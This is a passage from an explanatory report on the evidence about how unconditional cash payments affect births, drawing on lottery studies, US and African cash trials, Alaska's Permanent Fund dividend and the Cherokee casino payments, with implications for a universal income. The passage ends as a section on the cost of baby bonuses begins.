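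Winners might also treat a lump sum differently from a regular payment. Tsai and colleagues think a universal income might have a smaller effect than a prize of equal value. In the Swedish study, however, Cesarini and colleagues report little evidence that the form of the prize made much difference to its effects. Some scratch-card winners in that study got monthly payments for 10 to 50 years instead of a lump sum. There were only 266 of them, but their prizes were so large that they supplied about a third of the study's statistical information.

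### When everyone gets the money

A lottery winner becomes richer than the neighbours, but a universal income raises everyone's income at once. Some of what winners gain depends on other people not having won. In Taiwan, for example, winning parents moved to neighbourhoods that ranked in the top half for sending young people to leading universities. A universal income could not give every family this advantage, because half of all neighbourhoods would still rank in the bottom half.

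The same problem could affect marriage. If male winners marry more because they have become richer than other men, giving every man the same amount would give none of them that advantage. Cesarini and colleagues say that in this case their estimates are probably an upper bound for the effect of a general rise in wealth. But if couples are waiting until they have enough money to feel secure, a universal income could help many of them marry sooner.

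The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. In the United States, the effect on marriage stopped growing once prizes passed about $250,000, which suggests that people wanted enough money to marry and gained little from having more. In Sweden, women who married after a win tended to find higher-earning husbands, which looks more like competition for partners, but this result is tentative because few winners married. If marriage accounts for about 30% of the effect on births and that part disappeared entirely, the effect would fall from 0.02 children per recipient to about 0.013.

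Levi Pérez and Álvaro Muñiz found that marriages and births rose in Spanish provinces in years when Christmas lottery wins were concentrated there. Bulman and colleagues point out that the size of this effect cannot be compared with those in other studies without knowing how many people won or how much. Most people in those provinces probably won nothing, whereas Alaska pays a dividend to nearly all its residents.

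Lottery winners also live in a society of workers. They can earn wages on top of their prize, so they still lose pay if they stay at home with a baby. Lottery results can't test the baby boom in the earlier worked example, because that boom came from parents no longer giving up wages.

The American study suggests that time at home matters to some parents. Before winning, four times as many new parents were working or studying as were doing neither. But nearly two-thirds of the extra births in the year after a win were to people who were doing neither. Bulman and colleagues think the money let these winners stay at home while their child was young. In a post-labor economy, parents and everyone they knew would have that time without winning a lottery.

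## Randomised trials of regular cash payments

A randomised trial of monthly payments resembles a universal income more closely than a lottery prize does. Researchers decide whom to enrol, pick the recipients at random and pay them a fixed sum every month. But the trials are much smaller than the lottery studies, and their payments stop after a few years. The two main American trials of recent years together enrolled 4,000 people, compared with 888,000 in the American lottery study.

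### Baby's First Years

The Baby's First Years trial recruited 1,000 American mothers with incomes below the poverty line a day or two after they gave birth, between June 2018 and May 2019. A random 400 got $333 a month, which raised their income by 18% on average, and the other 600 got $20 a month. *A Research Note on Unconditional Cash Transfers and Fertility* (Costanzo, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) counts later pregnancies and births among the 957 mothers who answered a survey around the child's second or third birthday.

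| Outcome | $333 a month | $20 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnant again by the two-year survey | 29.3% | 24.6% |
| Another birth by the two-year survey | 16.4% | 13.0% |
| Another birth by the three-year survey | 25.8% | 23.7% |

None of these gaps is statistically significant by the usual standard. After adjusting for small differences between the groups, the larger payment raised the share of mothers who had another birth within three years by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 4.0-point decrease to a 7.4-point increase.

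The trial was too small to reliably detect a modest effect. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 7.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which is about a third of the birth rate in the $20 group. If the money had raised births by a tenth, the trial would probably have missed the difference of 2.4 points.

The evidence for more pregnancies is a little stronger. At the three-year survey, 33.8% of the mothers in the $333 group were pregnant or had been pregnant in the first two years, compared with 28.0% of the other mothers. Chance alone would produce an adjusted gap that large about 7% of the time. Some of these pregnancies may have led to births after the survey, and others may have ended in miscarriages or abortions, which the survey didn't ask about.

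The money may also have brought some births forward. Mothers who received $333 were more likely to have another baby in the second year, but the two groups were similar by the end of the third. Among mothers who had another baby, those on the larger payment had it about a month and a half sooner, though this difference could easily be chance. American lottery winners showed the same pattern.

Mothers who lived with a husband or partner when they joined seemed to respond most. Within three years, the larger payment raised their chance of another birth by an estimated 7.3 percentage points and lowered it by 2.0 points for other mothers. That fits the idea that couples who already want another child go ahead when they have more money. But the difference between the groups isn't statistically significant either, and splitting a small sample in several ways will often make one group stand out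 by chance.

Every mother in the trial had just had a baby, and on average they already had 2.5 children, so the trial could not measure the effect of payments on first births. First births responded more than later births to lottery wins in Taiwan and, according to research that Costanzo and colleagues cite, to Alaska's dividend and the Cherokee casino payments.

### OpenResearch's $1,000 a month

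OpenResearch, a non-profit research organisation, studied a payment three times as large. From November 2020 to October 2023, two charities in Texas and Illinois paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month and 2,000 others $50 a month. The charities recruited people aged 21 to 40, about 40% of whom had no children at home. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants' household income averaged about $29,900 a year, so the larger payment raised it by roughly 40%.

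A trial that measures hundreds of outcomes will show some apparent effects by chance, so it helps if researchers specify in advance which outcomes they care about. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues did this for OpenResearch in *Design for "The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers"*, which lists birth outcomes and fertility first among nine groups of outcomes related to children. The Baby's First Years team did not register its main fertility measures in advance.

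*The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found no effect on births. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the paper's figures.

| Measure over the three years | $50 group | Effect of $1,000 a month | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| New children per person (surveys) | 0.19 | +0.001 | −0.032 to +0.034 |
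| Births per person (official records) | 0.14 | −0.011 | −0.042 to +0.020 |
| Share with any new child (surveys) | 16% | −0.6 points | −3.0 to +1.8 points |

The surveys reached almost everyone but relied on people's own reports and counted adopted children. The official records covered 2,600 people and may have missed some births, because the US Census Bureau links children to parents by name and address. The result is more convincing because the two sources agree despite having different weaknesses. Krause and colleagues say they can rule out increases in births of more than about 15%.

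Combining the two trials, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a change in births of about −1%, with a plausible range of −13% to +12%. This estimate is rough because the payments and the participants differed. The trials are the best evidence so far against the fear that a guaranteed income would quickly set off a baby boom among the poor, but they don't rule out a rise of 5 or 10%.

There was again weak evidence of more pregnancies. About 9% of the $50 group reported a recent positive pregnancy test, and the larger payment raised this by 1.6 points. Among the 425 people who reported a positive test, the larger payment raised the share who had an abortion or planned one by 4.7 points, from 7%. Neither result is statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. If both effects are real, they could explain why pregnancies rose but births did not.

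A third American trial, Chelsea Eats, paid poor households in Chelsea, Massachusetts, $400 a month for nine months from November 2020. Krause and colleagues report that the payments raised the probability of pregnancy by about 2 percentage points. All three trials suggest more pregnancies, so a small effect is plausible. But neither of the two trials that followed people for three years found a clear increase in births.

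The response may have been weak partly because few of the OpenResearch participants wanted a baby soon. On a scale from 1 to 10, the $50 group rated their desire for a pregnancy in the next year at 2.2 on average. The larger payment didn't change this desire and had no clear effect on contraceptive use. Extra money can lead people to have a child they already want sooner, but three years may be too short for it to change how many children they want.

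### What recipients did with the money and time

Vivalt and colleagues found that the larger payment reduced recipients' work by one to two hours a week compared with the $50 group. Their partners cut back by a similar amount, and labour market participation fell by 3.9 percentage points. Most of the freed time went to leisure. The researchers could rule out even small changes in childcare time, although Krause and colleagues warn that surveys measure this badly because parents often look after children while doing something else.

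In interviews with the OpenResearch team, many single parents said they had used the money to cut their hours or change jobs so they could spend more time with their children. The American lottery winners who stayed at home after a birth made a similar choice. But a payment that ends after three years gives people little reason to leave a good job, so the trial is weak evidence of what parents would do if they never needed to work again.

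Parents spent only a little more on their children. In the OpenResearch trial, spending on things such as children's clothes, childcare and baby items rose by $32 a month, out of an extra $950. They also spent more on the whole household's food and medical care, and children presumably got some of that. In Baby's First Years, mothers spent about $68 a month more on the new baby, out of an extra $313. Part of the difference may be because the Baby's First Years payments came on a debit card labelled "4MyBaby", whereas the OpenResearch money had no stated purpose.

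These figures give limited support to Becker's idea that richer parents spend more on each child instead of having more children. Parents spent more per child and did not clearly have more children. But most of the money went to other things, and parents in both trials had only a few years to change their plans.

The OpenResearch payments also had no significant effect on marriage or divorce. In Baby's First Years, mothers on the larger payment were more likely to be married after one year, but the difference had disappeared by later surveys. The early rise in marriages among single American lottery winners also shrank with time.

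### The negative income tax experiments

The US government ran four earlier experiments between 1968 and 1980, and Canada ran one. They tested a negative income tax, which guarantees every family a minimum income through a payment that shrinks as the family earns more. If the payment falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, a family in which a parent gives up $9,000 in wages to care for a baby loses only $4,500, because its payment rises by $4,500.

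In theory, a scheme like this should raise births, because it makes families richer and reduces the pay they lose by having a child. It therefore resembles an economy without work more closely than a flat monthly payment does.

According to Costanzo and colleagues, results from one site suggested that the payments lowered fertility, no effect was found at another, and results from a third were mixed. The effects on work were more consistent. Across the American experiments, estimates of the fall in working hours ranged from 5% to 7.9% for men and from 17% to 21.1% for married women with children. These women were also the group most likely to be deciding whether to have another baby, but they did not have more children at every site.

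That would be good evidence against a large baby boom if the experiments had been sound. Miller and colleagues list several failings, including mistakes in the random assignment, families who declined to take part, and different dropout rates among families on different payments. The last of these could easily distort a count of births. Families who got little money had less reason to keep answering surveys, and if the ones with new babies stopped first, the payments would appear to have raised births. The experiments are also half a century old, and their main purpose was to study work.

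### Teenage births and total births in Africa

Most recipients of a worldwide universal income would live in poorer countries, where birth rates are often higher and a few dollars a month can make a big difference to a household. Several trials in Africa have measured births and found no sign of a large increase.

Zambia's Child Grant Programme paid every eligible household the same amount regardless of size, so another baby brought no extra money. *Unconditional Government Social Cash Transfer in Africa Does Not Increase Fertility* (Palermo et al., 2016) compared communities randomly assigned to the programme with others that had to wait, and found no effect on overall fertility after four years. As in Baby's First Years, the households already had a young child when they joined, so the trial mostly tested whether cash leads to further births.

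In Malawi, cash delayed births among teenagers. *Cash or Condition?* (Baird, McIntosh and Özler, 2011) studied a two-year programme for girls and young women who had never married. Some got money only if they attended school, and others got it unconditionally. By the end, those offered unconditional money were 27% less likely to have been pregnant than those offered nothing, and 44% less likely to have married. The reduction came entirely from girls who had dropped out of school, probably because girls with some money of their own had less need of a husband to support them.

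*When the Money Runs Out* (2019), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that the effects on teenage pregnancy and early marriage had disappeared within two years of the last payment. Like the American lottery wins, the payments affected when people had children, but they delayed births rather than bringing them forward.

A Kenyan programme for households looking after orphans and other vulnerable children had a similar effect. Handa and colleagues (2015) studied 1,549 girls and young women aged 12 to 24 in a randomised trial. Four years after the programme began, those in households that received the money were 5 percentage points less likely to have been pregnant. They were no less likely to have married early, so delayed marriage does not explain the fall in Kenya.

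Later births slow population growth even if women have the same number of children. Suppose each generation is 1.5 times the size of the one before. In a century, the population grows to about 4.8 times its size if mothers are 26 on average when their children are born, and about 4.5 times if they are 27. A permanent income that kept delaying first births would have this effect in every generation, whereas the Malawian payments stopped and the young women caught up.

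### Programmes that pay for a pregnancy

Neither the Zambian nor the Malawian programme gave anyone more money for having a baby, but a programme in northern Nigeria did. Once a urine test confirmed she was pregnant, a woman could get about $22 a month, roughly what women there earned, until the child was two. Enrolment stayed open for four years, but each woman could receive payments for only one child.

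Carneiro, Kraftman and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating birth timing to access cash transfers?*, followed 1,743 women in 210 villages who were not pregnant when the programme began. They expected some couples to hurry to have a baby to get the payments. Nearly three-quarters of the households lived in extreme poverty, most depended on farming, and many ran short of food before the harvest. A steady payment was therefore worth a lot to them, and they had reason to doubt that it would still be available in four years.

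The programme hardly changed the number of births. Women in villages without it had an average of 1.44 children over the four years, and the programme added 0.02, with a plausible range of −0.06 to +0.10. Women in the programme villages were about 3% more likely to become pregnant in any given month, but this difference could be due to chance. The average gap between births didn't clearly change either.

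The one warning sign was an increase in very short gaps between births. In villages without the programme, 11.6% of babies were born within 24 months of an older sibling, and the programme raised this by 5.1 percentage points. The effect is weaker with a cut-off of 22 or 26 months, so it may be partly chance. A real increase would matter because closely spaced births are more dangerous for both mother and child.

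Carneiro and colleagues think the response was small because women controlled the money. Husbands had more say over when to have children, but three-quarters of the women could decide alone how to spend the payments. The women put much of the money into their own livestock and small trading businesses and gave little to their husbands. After four years they earned $17 a month more than women in the other villages. Husbands therefore had less to gain from an early pregnancy, while their wives would have borne most of the health risks.

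This explanation fits the spending data, but the trial didn't vary who controlled the money, so it didn't test the explanation. The researchers expect stronger effects on birth timing in countries such as Ethiopia, Mozambique and Afghanistan, where women have less control over money and fewer ways to earn it. The explanation also depends on women having something to invest in. If machines took over farming and petty trade, women in these villages might lose the businesses that made the payments worth more to them than to their husbands.

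The payment rules are a simpler explanation for the small response in total births. About 87% of women in the comparison villages had a child within the four years anyway, so most women could collect the money without changing their plans, and they received nothing more for a second baby.

Honduras's family assistance scheme made payments to poor families with pregnant women or young children, and a family could gain a payment by having a baby after the scheme had started. *Unintended Effects of Poverty Programmes on Childbearing in Less Developed Countries* (Stecklov and colleagues, 2007) used the scheme's randomised trial to estimate that the payments may have raised fertility by 2 to 4 percentage points. It found no net effect in similar programmes in Mexico and Nicaragua, which did not reward new births in this way.

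Carneiro and colleagues cite later work that found the Nicaraguan programme lengthened the gaps between births. The programme also improved access to contraceptives and required families to meet conditions on health and schooling, so the money may not have been the cause.

A universal income that pays for every child would create incentives more like those in Honduras than in Zambia. It would go further than the Honduran programme, since each baby would bring a payment for life. An adults-only income, or one that saved the child's share until adulthood, would be closer to the Zambian programme. The Honduran results come from one country and a modest payment, but they suggest that the rules for children could affect births more than the income adults receive.

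### Cash and child survival

Cash can also increase a population by keeping children alive. In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly gave one-time payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in villages chosen at random. *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) used data on over 100,000 births in 653 villages and found that the money cut deaths before the first birthday by 48% and before the age of five by 45%. Death rates largely returned to their earlier level after the payments ended.

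Government programmes seem to have smaller effects. *The Effects of Cash Transfer Programmes on Adult and Child Mortality in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Richterman and colleagues, 2023) compared countries before and after they introduced large programmes, and estimated that deaths among children under five fell by about 8%. The study had no random assignment, so other improvements at the same time could have affected the result. Its estimate also averages over everyone in a country, including families who got nothing, while the Kenyan study looked at households that received a large sum.

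Even halving infant deaths would increase the number of surviving children only slightly. If cash payments cut deaths before the first birthday from 40 to 20 per 1,000 babies, the number who survive would rise from 960 to 980, or by about 2%. Women who have five children would each have, on average, 0.1 more who live past infancy. In rich countries, where about 5 in 1,000 babies or fewer die, preventing every infant death would add at most about 0.5%.

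Parents may also have fewer babies when fewer children die. Some couples have another child after one dies, and some have extra children in case they lose one. Breastfeeding also delays the next pregnancy, so a mother whose baby dies can become pregnant again sooner. These effects would offset part of the 2%, and over the long run they could outweigh it. The Kenyan payments could not show this, because the fall in deaths was too brief for parents to rely on it.

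### From a three-year payment to a lifetime income

The OpenResearch payment is small next to the cost of raising a child, though it looks large next to a poor household's yearly income. Over three years, recipients got $34,200 more than the $50 group. At the pooled rate from the lottery studies, that should have led to about 0.003 more children per person.

The OpenResearch trial would have needed more than 600,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small effect. Its null result is consistent with the lottery studies, but also with no effect or one several times larger. The trial can reject the idea that births rise in proportion to current income, as they do in the simple model from the section on theory. With incomes up by 40%, births would then have risen by well over 15%.

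Even that conclusion depends on how people treat money they know will stop. A couple who get $1,000 a month for three years can't count on it when a child is five. Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients spent nearly all the money as it came or used it to work less, which left little to save for a future child. Parents who got the larger payment had somewhat worse mental health than the others in the final year, perhaps because they worried about the payments ending. People with a secure income for life might be more willing to have a child.

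Temporary payments could also exaggerate the effect on births over a short period, if people who already plan to have a baby do so while the money lasts. A trial comparing three-year payments with payments guaranteed for 20 years could separate these possibilities, but it would still need very many participants to measure the effect on births.

The evidence on first births is also limited. OpenResearch enrolled 1,271 people without children at home, and 247 of them became parents during the study. By a rough calculation, a comparison restricted to this group could reliably detect only an increase of about a third or more. It could therefore have missed an effect as large as the one in the American lottery study, where first births rose by a fifth in the year after a win.

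The participants in all these trials were poor, unlike most people in rich countries. Poor families may respond more to cash because they have no savings, as the Taiwanese lottery results suggest. But losing wages would change life most for people with well-paid careers, and no trial has paid such people enough to replace their salaries.

Researchers will also not know for many years whether these payments changed completed fertility. The mothers in Baby's First Years were 27 on average when they joined, and most will not reach their mid-forties until the second half of the 2030s. The youngest OpenResearch participants will reach that age in the 2040s, about 20 years after their last payment.

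## Permanent dividends paid to whole communities

Alaska comes closer to providing a permanent income than any of the trials did. The state has paid its residents a dividend every year since 1982. Girls who were 15 that year turned 45 in 2012, so researchers can already count how many children they had during their childbearing years.

Alaska's dividend is the closest existing example of a universal income paid from a publicly owned fund. Unlike a lottery prize, it reaches nearly everyone in the state at the same time.

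### How Alaska's dividend works

A 1976 constitutional amendment required Alaska to put at least a quarter of its oil royalties into an investment fund, the Alaska Permanent Fund. The fund's earnings pay for an annual dividend, which is the same for every resident regardless of age, income or employment. Bullinger, Packham and Raissian (2023), in *Effects of Universal and Unconditional Cash Transfers on Child Abuse and Neglect*, put the historical average at $1,600 a year and say that over 92% of the population collects it. The amount varies with the fund's investment returns, from about $300 to over $2,000 according to Luo and Zhou. In 2024 it was $1,702, so a family of four received $6,808.

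Children get the full Alaska dividend. Adults must have lived in the state for a whole calendar year to qualify, but babies born during that year qualify too. The state usually pays the following October, so the first payment comes when a baby born in December is about 10 months old, or when one born in January is about 22 months old. Parents claim the money for their children and can spend it however they like. Zhou (2022), in *Essays on Integrating Families and Demographics into Macroeconomics*, estimates that the dividends for an extra child are worth almost $20,000 to the parents in present value.

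The dividend is therefore partly unconditional and partly child-linked, like a universal income that includes newborns.

### Births in the first years

Births in Alaska rose after the dividend began. *Economic Incentives Surrounding Fertility* (Yonzan, Timilsina and Kelly, 2020) estimated the effect by comparing Alaska with a synthetic control, a mix of other states weighted to resemble Alaska as closely as possible before the dividend started. Births in the mix provide an estimate of what would have happened in Alaska without the dividend.

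From 1982 to 1988, Alaska had an average of 11.3 more births a year per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 than its synthetic control, an increase of about 13%. Births rose by 12% among women aged 20 to 24, 14% among those aged 25 to 34 and 17% among those aged 35 to 44. Neither teenage births nor abortions changed clearly, so Yonzan and colleagues think the extra babies were planned.

An increase of 13% would lift the American total fertility rate from 1.57 to about 1.77 if it lasted. But a timing effect would be largest in the first years of a payment. Yonzan and colleagues also found shorter gaps between births, so some parents were probably having their next child sooner.

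In *Three Essays on the Economics of Fertility*, Collins (2016) similarly compared Alaskans with other Americans, using birth records and census data. She found a statistically significant effect on yearly fertility, but described it as relatively modest and short-lived.

### Larger and smaller payments

In *Examining the Effects of a Universal Cash Transfer on Fertility*, Cowan and Douds (2022) compared years with larger and smaller dividends and found that births rose one and two years after larger payments. They estimated that two average payments, rather than two minimum payments, would raise births from 80.0 to 86.5 per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44, or by about 8%.

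First births increased most. Kiara Wyndham-Douds, who co-wrote the study, said in Jilani's interview *Can a universal basic income solve America's baby bust?* that the increases were greatest among unmarried people, people without a high school education and Alaska Natives. The pattern resembles the Taiwanese lottery results, in which childless people and people without savings responded most. As in the study of the dividend's first years, the abortion rate didn't change.

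This method avoids some of the problems of comparing Alaska with other states, because the size of the payment depends on the fund's investments and not on Alaska's economy or its residents' behaviour. But everyone gets the same amount in a given year, so if something else raised births across the state after a few of the larger payments, its effect would be hard to separate from that of the money.

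The study also can't show whether the payments led Alaskans to have more children in total or only to have them earlier. Wyndham-Douds said in the interview that the payments at least led people to become parents sooner.

### How Luo and Zhou separate timing from family size

Luo and Zhou developed a method for answering that question before every woman has finished having children. They used the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households, from 1976 to 2025. The data contain over 17 million yearly observations of women aged 15 to 44, about 250,000 of them in Alaska. They count a woman as having had a birth if her youngest child at home is under one.

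The study first divides women into groups by birth cohort and age, such as women born in the late 1960s at ages 21 to 23. It then estimates the dividend's effect on each group by difference-in-differences, comparing Alaska with the other states and using women of the same ages in 1976 to 1981 as the baseline.

Next, they split each estimate into two parts:

effect on a cohort at a given age = cohort part + age part

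The age part follows the same pattern in every cohort and must add up to zero over the childbearing years, so it can move births from one age to another but can't change their total. The cohort part is the average yearly effect on a given cohort, so multiplying it by 30 years of childbearing gives the change in completed fertility.

Suppose a cohort is still young and there are only two age groups, each covering 15 years, with effects measured in births per 1,000 women per year.

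| Cohort | Effect at 15 to 29 | Effect at 30 to 44 | Cohort part | Change in completed fertility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | +12 | −4 | +4 | +0.12 children |
| Younger | +9 | −7 (predicted) | +1 | +0.03 children |

The older cohort's average effect is +4, so its age parts are +8 at younger ages and −8 at older ages. The younger cohort hasn't reached 30 yet. If its age parts are the same, its cohort part must be 9 − 8, or +1, and its effect after 30 should be 1 − 8, or −7. Counting only the extra births so far would give 0.135 more children per woman, over four times the predicted lifetime effect.

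Luo and Zhou then fit a smooth curve through the estimated cohort parts and extend it by 25 years, to women born in the early 2040s. They try several ways of weighting the cohorts, including giving more weight to recent or more precisely estimated ones. Finally, they add the cohort and age parts back together to calculate how the dividend changed the total fertility rate in each year.

### Earlier births and slightly larger families

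The dividend mainly brought births forward. Its effect on the yearly chance of having a baby was highest at ages 21 to 23, about 1.7 percentage points above the average effect across all ages, and lowest at around 33 to 35.

A general rise in births could produce a milder version of this pattern. If births rose by 5% at every age, the number of births would increase most at the ages when most women have children, and the increase at other ages would be below average. But the smallest increases would be at the youngest and oldest ages, when few women give birth. A low point at 33 to 35 fits better with women having had some of those babies in their twenties.

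Family size also rose for some cohorts, most of all for women born in the late 1960s, who had about 0.1 more children each. The estimates are smaller for women born in the 1940s and 1950s, and close to zero or slightly negative for those born from the 1980s onwards. The projections for women born between 2020 and 2044 are all near zero.

The effect on the total fertility rate was largest in the mid-1980s, when it was much greater than the effect on any cohort's completed fertility. This could explain why studies of yearly births found such large increases, since the 13% rise came from the years when women having children earlier would have inflated the rate most.

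### How far to trust the method

The projections depend on the assumption that the dividend changed the timing of births in the same way for every cohort. Luo and Zhou tested this by checking whether the age pattern shifted steadily from older to younger cohorts, and found no sign that it did (p = 0.67). The test would not detect a less regular change, such as a different pattern in only the middle cohorts. The cohort and age parts together explain 47% of the variation between groups. The rest could be sampling error or differences that the method leaves out.

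Luo and Zhou also have to assume that conditions specific to a calendar year, such as an unusually large dividend, don't change the effect. They can't test this directly, because a woman's birth year and age together determine the calendar year. As a partial check, they allowed the effect to vary by year and assumed instead that the dividend did not shift the timing of births after 39. The yearly effects were small and the cohort results changed little. The results also held up when they compared Alaska mainly with similar states, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two sets of group estimates.

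The common age pattern is least plausible for women who were in their thirties in 1982. In this model, births at 34 fall because women have had some of those babies earlier. But a woman who was 34 when the dividend began had received nothing at 22, so she had no reason to have fewer children at 34. Yonzan and colleagues found that births to women aged 35 to 44 rose. The estimates for the oldest cohorts are also multiplied by 30 years, although some of these women were eligible for the dividend for only a few of their childbearing years. The result for women born in the late 1960s is more reliable because they were in their teens when payments started.

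Estimates for recent cohorts have a different problem because the comparison spans more than three decades. For 25-year-olds in 2015, the method compares the birth-rate gap between Alaska and other states in that year with the gap in 1976 to 1981, so it counts anything else that changed the gap as an effect of the dividend. An estimate near zero could therefore mean that the dividend had no effect or that some other change offset its effect.

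Zhou's earlier dissertation used a simpler method and found a bigger increase. It compared women aged 40 to 55 in Alaska and elsewhere by how many children they said they had had, so it didn't need to project future births. Among women surveyed from 2006 to 2018, the dividend appeared to add 0.17 children per woman, with a plausible range of 0.11 to 0.23. The estimate was 0.30 for women who had never been to college and 0.11 for those who had.

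Zhou describes these women as fully exposed to the dividend, but the oldest were 31 when it began. The sample also includes women who moved to Alaska after having their children somewhere else. Together, the two studies suggest an increase of 0.1 to 0.2 children for the generation that came of age with the dividend, unless differences between Alaska and other states distorted both results.

### Why the effect may have faded

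Women born in 1985 grew up with the dividend and were eligible for it throughout their childbearing years. If longer exposure led to larger families, they should have responded at least as strongly as women born in the late 1960s.

The effect may have been short-lived because people got used to the money. Collins interprets it using the economist Richard Easterlin's idea that people decide whether they can afford children by comparing their income with the standard of living they expect. The first recipients suddenly had more than they expected, but their children grew up with the dividend and may have seen it as part of a normal income.

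If this is right, a universal income could raise births for one generation and then have little further effect. A forecast that assumed a permanent increase would be far too high. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, though, because Collins inferred the change in expectations from birth rates.

Other explanations are possible. If wages grow while the dividend keeps roughly the same purchasing power, the dividend becomes a smaller share of people's income and may matter less to them. Luo and Zhou also mention changes in who lives in Alaska, and errors caused by incomplete data. Women born in the 1990s were still in their late twenties or early thirties in 2025, so the estimates for them could change substantially.

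### The Cherokee casino payments

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in western North Carolina, has paid its members a share of its casino revenue since 1996. The payments are much larger than Alaska's, averaging about $5,000 a year per adult, according to *Family cash transfers in childhood and birthing persons and birth outcomes*. They don't depend on need or work, but only tribal members receive them.

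A Cherokee child's share goes into a trust fund until the child finishes high school or turns 21. Parents therefore can't spend a baby's share, so any effect on births should be closer to a pure income effect than in Alaska.

In *Casino-based cash transfers and fertility among the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians*, Singh, Gemmill and Bruckner (2023) looked at whether women were more likely to conceive soon after a payment. The tribe paid once a year in 1996 and 1997, and every June and December after that. The researchers used birth certificates to estimate the month of conception for births in three counties from 1990 to 2006. They adjusted for births to white women in the same counties, who were not eligible for the money but shared the local economy and health services.

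Among Cherokee women aged 20 and over, an average of 9.4 conceptions a month led to a birth. About 1.7 more of these conceptions than expected occurred one month after a payment, and 1.6 more three months after, increases of up to 18%. Over the 20 payments in the study, this adds up to about 70 extra births. The rise one month after payment was mainly in first births, and teenagers showed no clear response.

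The 18% applies only to particular months. If all 70 births were additional, births would have risen by about 6% over the ten years of payments. The evidence for even this increase is fairly weak. Singh and colleagues tested four delays in each of two age groups, and the two positive results have p-values of 0.03 and 0.04. With eight tests, one or two such results could easily be due to chance.

The study can't show whether the payments led to larger families, because some couples may just have waited for a payment before trying for a baby. It could also underestimate the effect, because comparing months close to a payment with other months would miss most of any increase spread evenly throughout the year.

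Singh and colleagues suggest that conceptions might rise when money arrives because some couples who already want a child feel able to have one. Others may become more willing to continue an unplanned pregnancy, or less financial stress may lead to fewer miscarriages. The payments came on a regular schedule, so a sudden response to one would suggest that having the cash matters, as well as expecting it.

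### The oil boom and migration

The effect of Alaska's dividend on births is hard to separate from the effect of the oil boom that paid for it. Pipeline construction brought many people to the state in the late 1970s, when researchers need stable birth rates for comparison. If young workers arrived for pipeline jobs and started families a few years later, births would have risen in the early 1980s even without a dividend. A synthetic control can correct for this only if other states had similar changes.

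Jones and Marinescu, in *Universal Cash Transfers and Inflation* (2022), tried to measure the Alaska dividend's effect on prices but couldn't find a group of states that matched Alaska well, probably because inflation was unusual around 1982. They found some signs that the dividend raised prices, but the result is very uncertain. If it did, higher prices offset part of each payment.

The early dividends were some of the smallest in the programme's history, yet the largest estimated effect on births comes from these years. A new and unexpected payment may affect people more than a familiar one, but the oil boom could also have caused part of the rise in births.

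Migration could affect the results in later decades too. People who want large families may be more likely to move to Alaska or stay there, because the dividend is worth more to them. Zhou cites a net migration rate of only about 0.1% during the years studied by Cowan and Douds. Luo and Zhou report that earlier research found no sign that the dividend changed migration. But net migration is the difference between arrivals and departures, so it can be close to zero while the kinds of people who live in the state change a lot.

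Turnover also makes completed fertility harder to measure, because the survey doesn't follow the same women through life. A cohort's births at age 22 come from the women who lived in Alaska at that age, and its births at 35 come from those who lived there 13 years later. If couples often have children in Alaska and then move away, the survey will miss their later years, when they have fewer births, and the cohort's total will look too high.

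Only Alaska had the dividend, and more survey data can't solve that problem. Surveying ten times as many women would give a more precise birth rate for the state, but it wouldn't show what the rate would have been without the payments.

### From $1,600 to a universal income

The effect of Alaska's dividend on family size is surprisingly large if it is only an income effect. At the 2% interest rate used in the lottery calculations, a couple who each receive $1,600 a year for 20 years get the equivalent of a lump sum of about $52,000. At the pooled lottery rate, that should lead to about 0.005 more children, but the increase for women born in the late 1960s was 0.1, about 20 times as large.

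The payments to children may explain much of the difference. In the theory section's example, a child costs parents $21,000 a year in money and lost pay. A $1,600 dividend would cover nearly 8% of that. Collins estimated that, in the short run, a 10% fall in the cost of a child led to about 16% more births. At that rate, the child's dividend alone would raise births by about 12%, close to the increase in the 1980s. But this short-run figure includes births that would have happened later anyway, so it overstates the effect on family size.

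No study has separated the effect of the child's dividend from that of the parents' own payments. Alaska has never paid only adults, so there is no adults-only period to compare against. The Cherokee payments come closer to an adults-only income, but the research on them covers only conceptions in the months just after a payment.

The dividend's small size also makes it hard to predict how a universal income would affect births. A payment people can live on might change their decisions in ways that a small yearly bonus doesn't, so there is little reason to expect the effect to grow in proportion to the payment. A universal income of $10,000 per person would be about six times as large as the dividend. If the effect did grow in proportion, an increase of 0.1 children per woman would become 0.6, enough to bring the United States back to replacement level, but the recent effect, which is close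 to zero, would remain so.

Iran has made a larger universal payment since 2010, giving every individual a fixed monthly sum. *The public health effects of interventions similar to basic income* reports that the money was at first more than enough for subsistence, but that inflation quickly eroded its value. A study of Iranian births could therefore observe the effect of a full income for only a short period.

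Alaskans, like lottery winners, would still lose wages if they stayed home with a baby. Bullinger and colleagues describe the dividend's effects on work as minimal, though some mothers of young children temporarily cut their hours.

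## Payments tied to having a child

Payments tied to having a child should raise births more per dollar than a universal income, because they lower the cost of having a child. Suppose a government has $1 million to spend on 1,000 couples, 100 of whom will have a baby this year. It could give every couple $1,000 whether or not they have a baby, or give $10,000 to each couple that has one.

Payments tied to having a child seem to produce additional births for far less money than lottery winnings do. At the pooled rate from the lottery studies, one additional child takes about $10.5 million in prizes, while most estimates for baby bonuses are between about $15,000 and a few hundred thousand dollars. Part of the gap arises because bonus studies often count babies whose parents would have had them a little later anyway, but timing alone could hardly explain a gap this large.

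### Counting the cost in Flint

The cost per additional birth is total programme spending divided by the births that would not have happened without it. It is always much higher than the payment itself, because a government can't tell which parents needed the money to make up their minds and has to pay all of them. If a payment of *s* raises births by a fraction *g*, then:

cost per additional birth = s × (1 + g) / g

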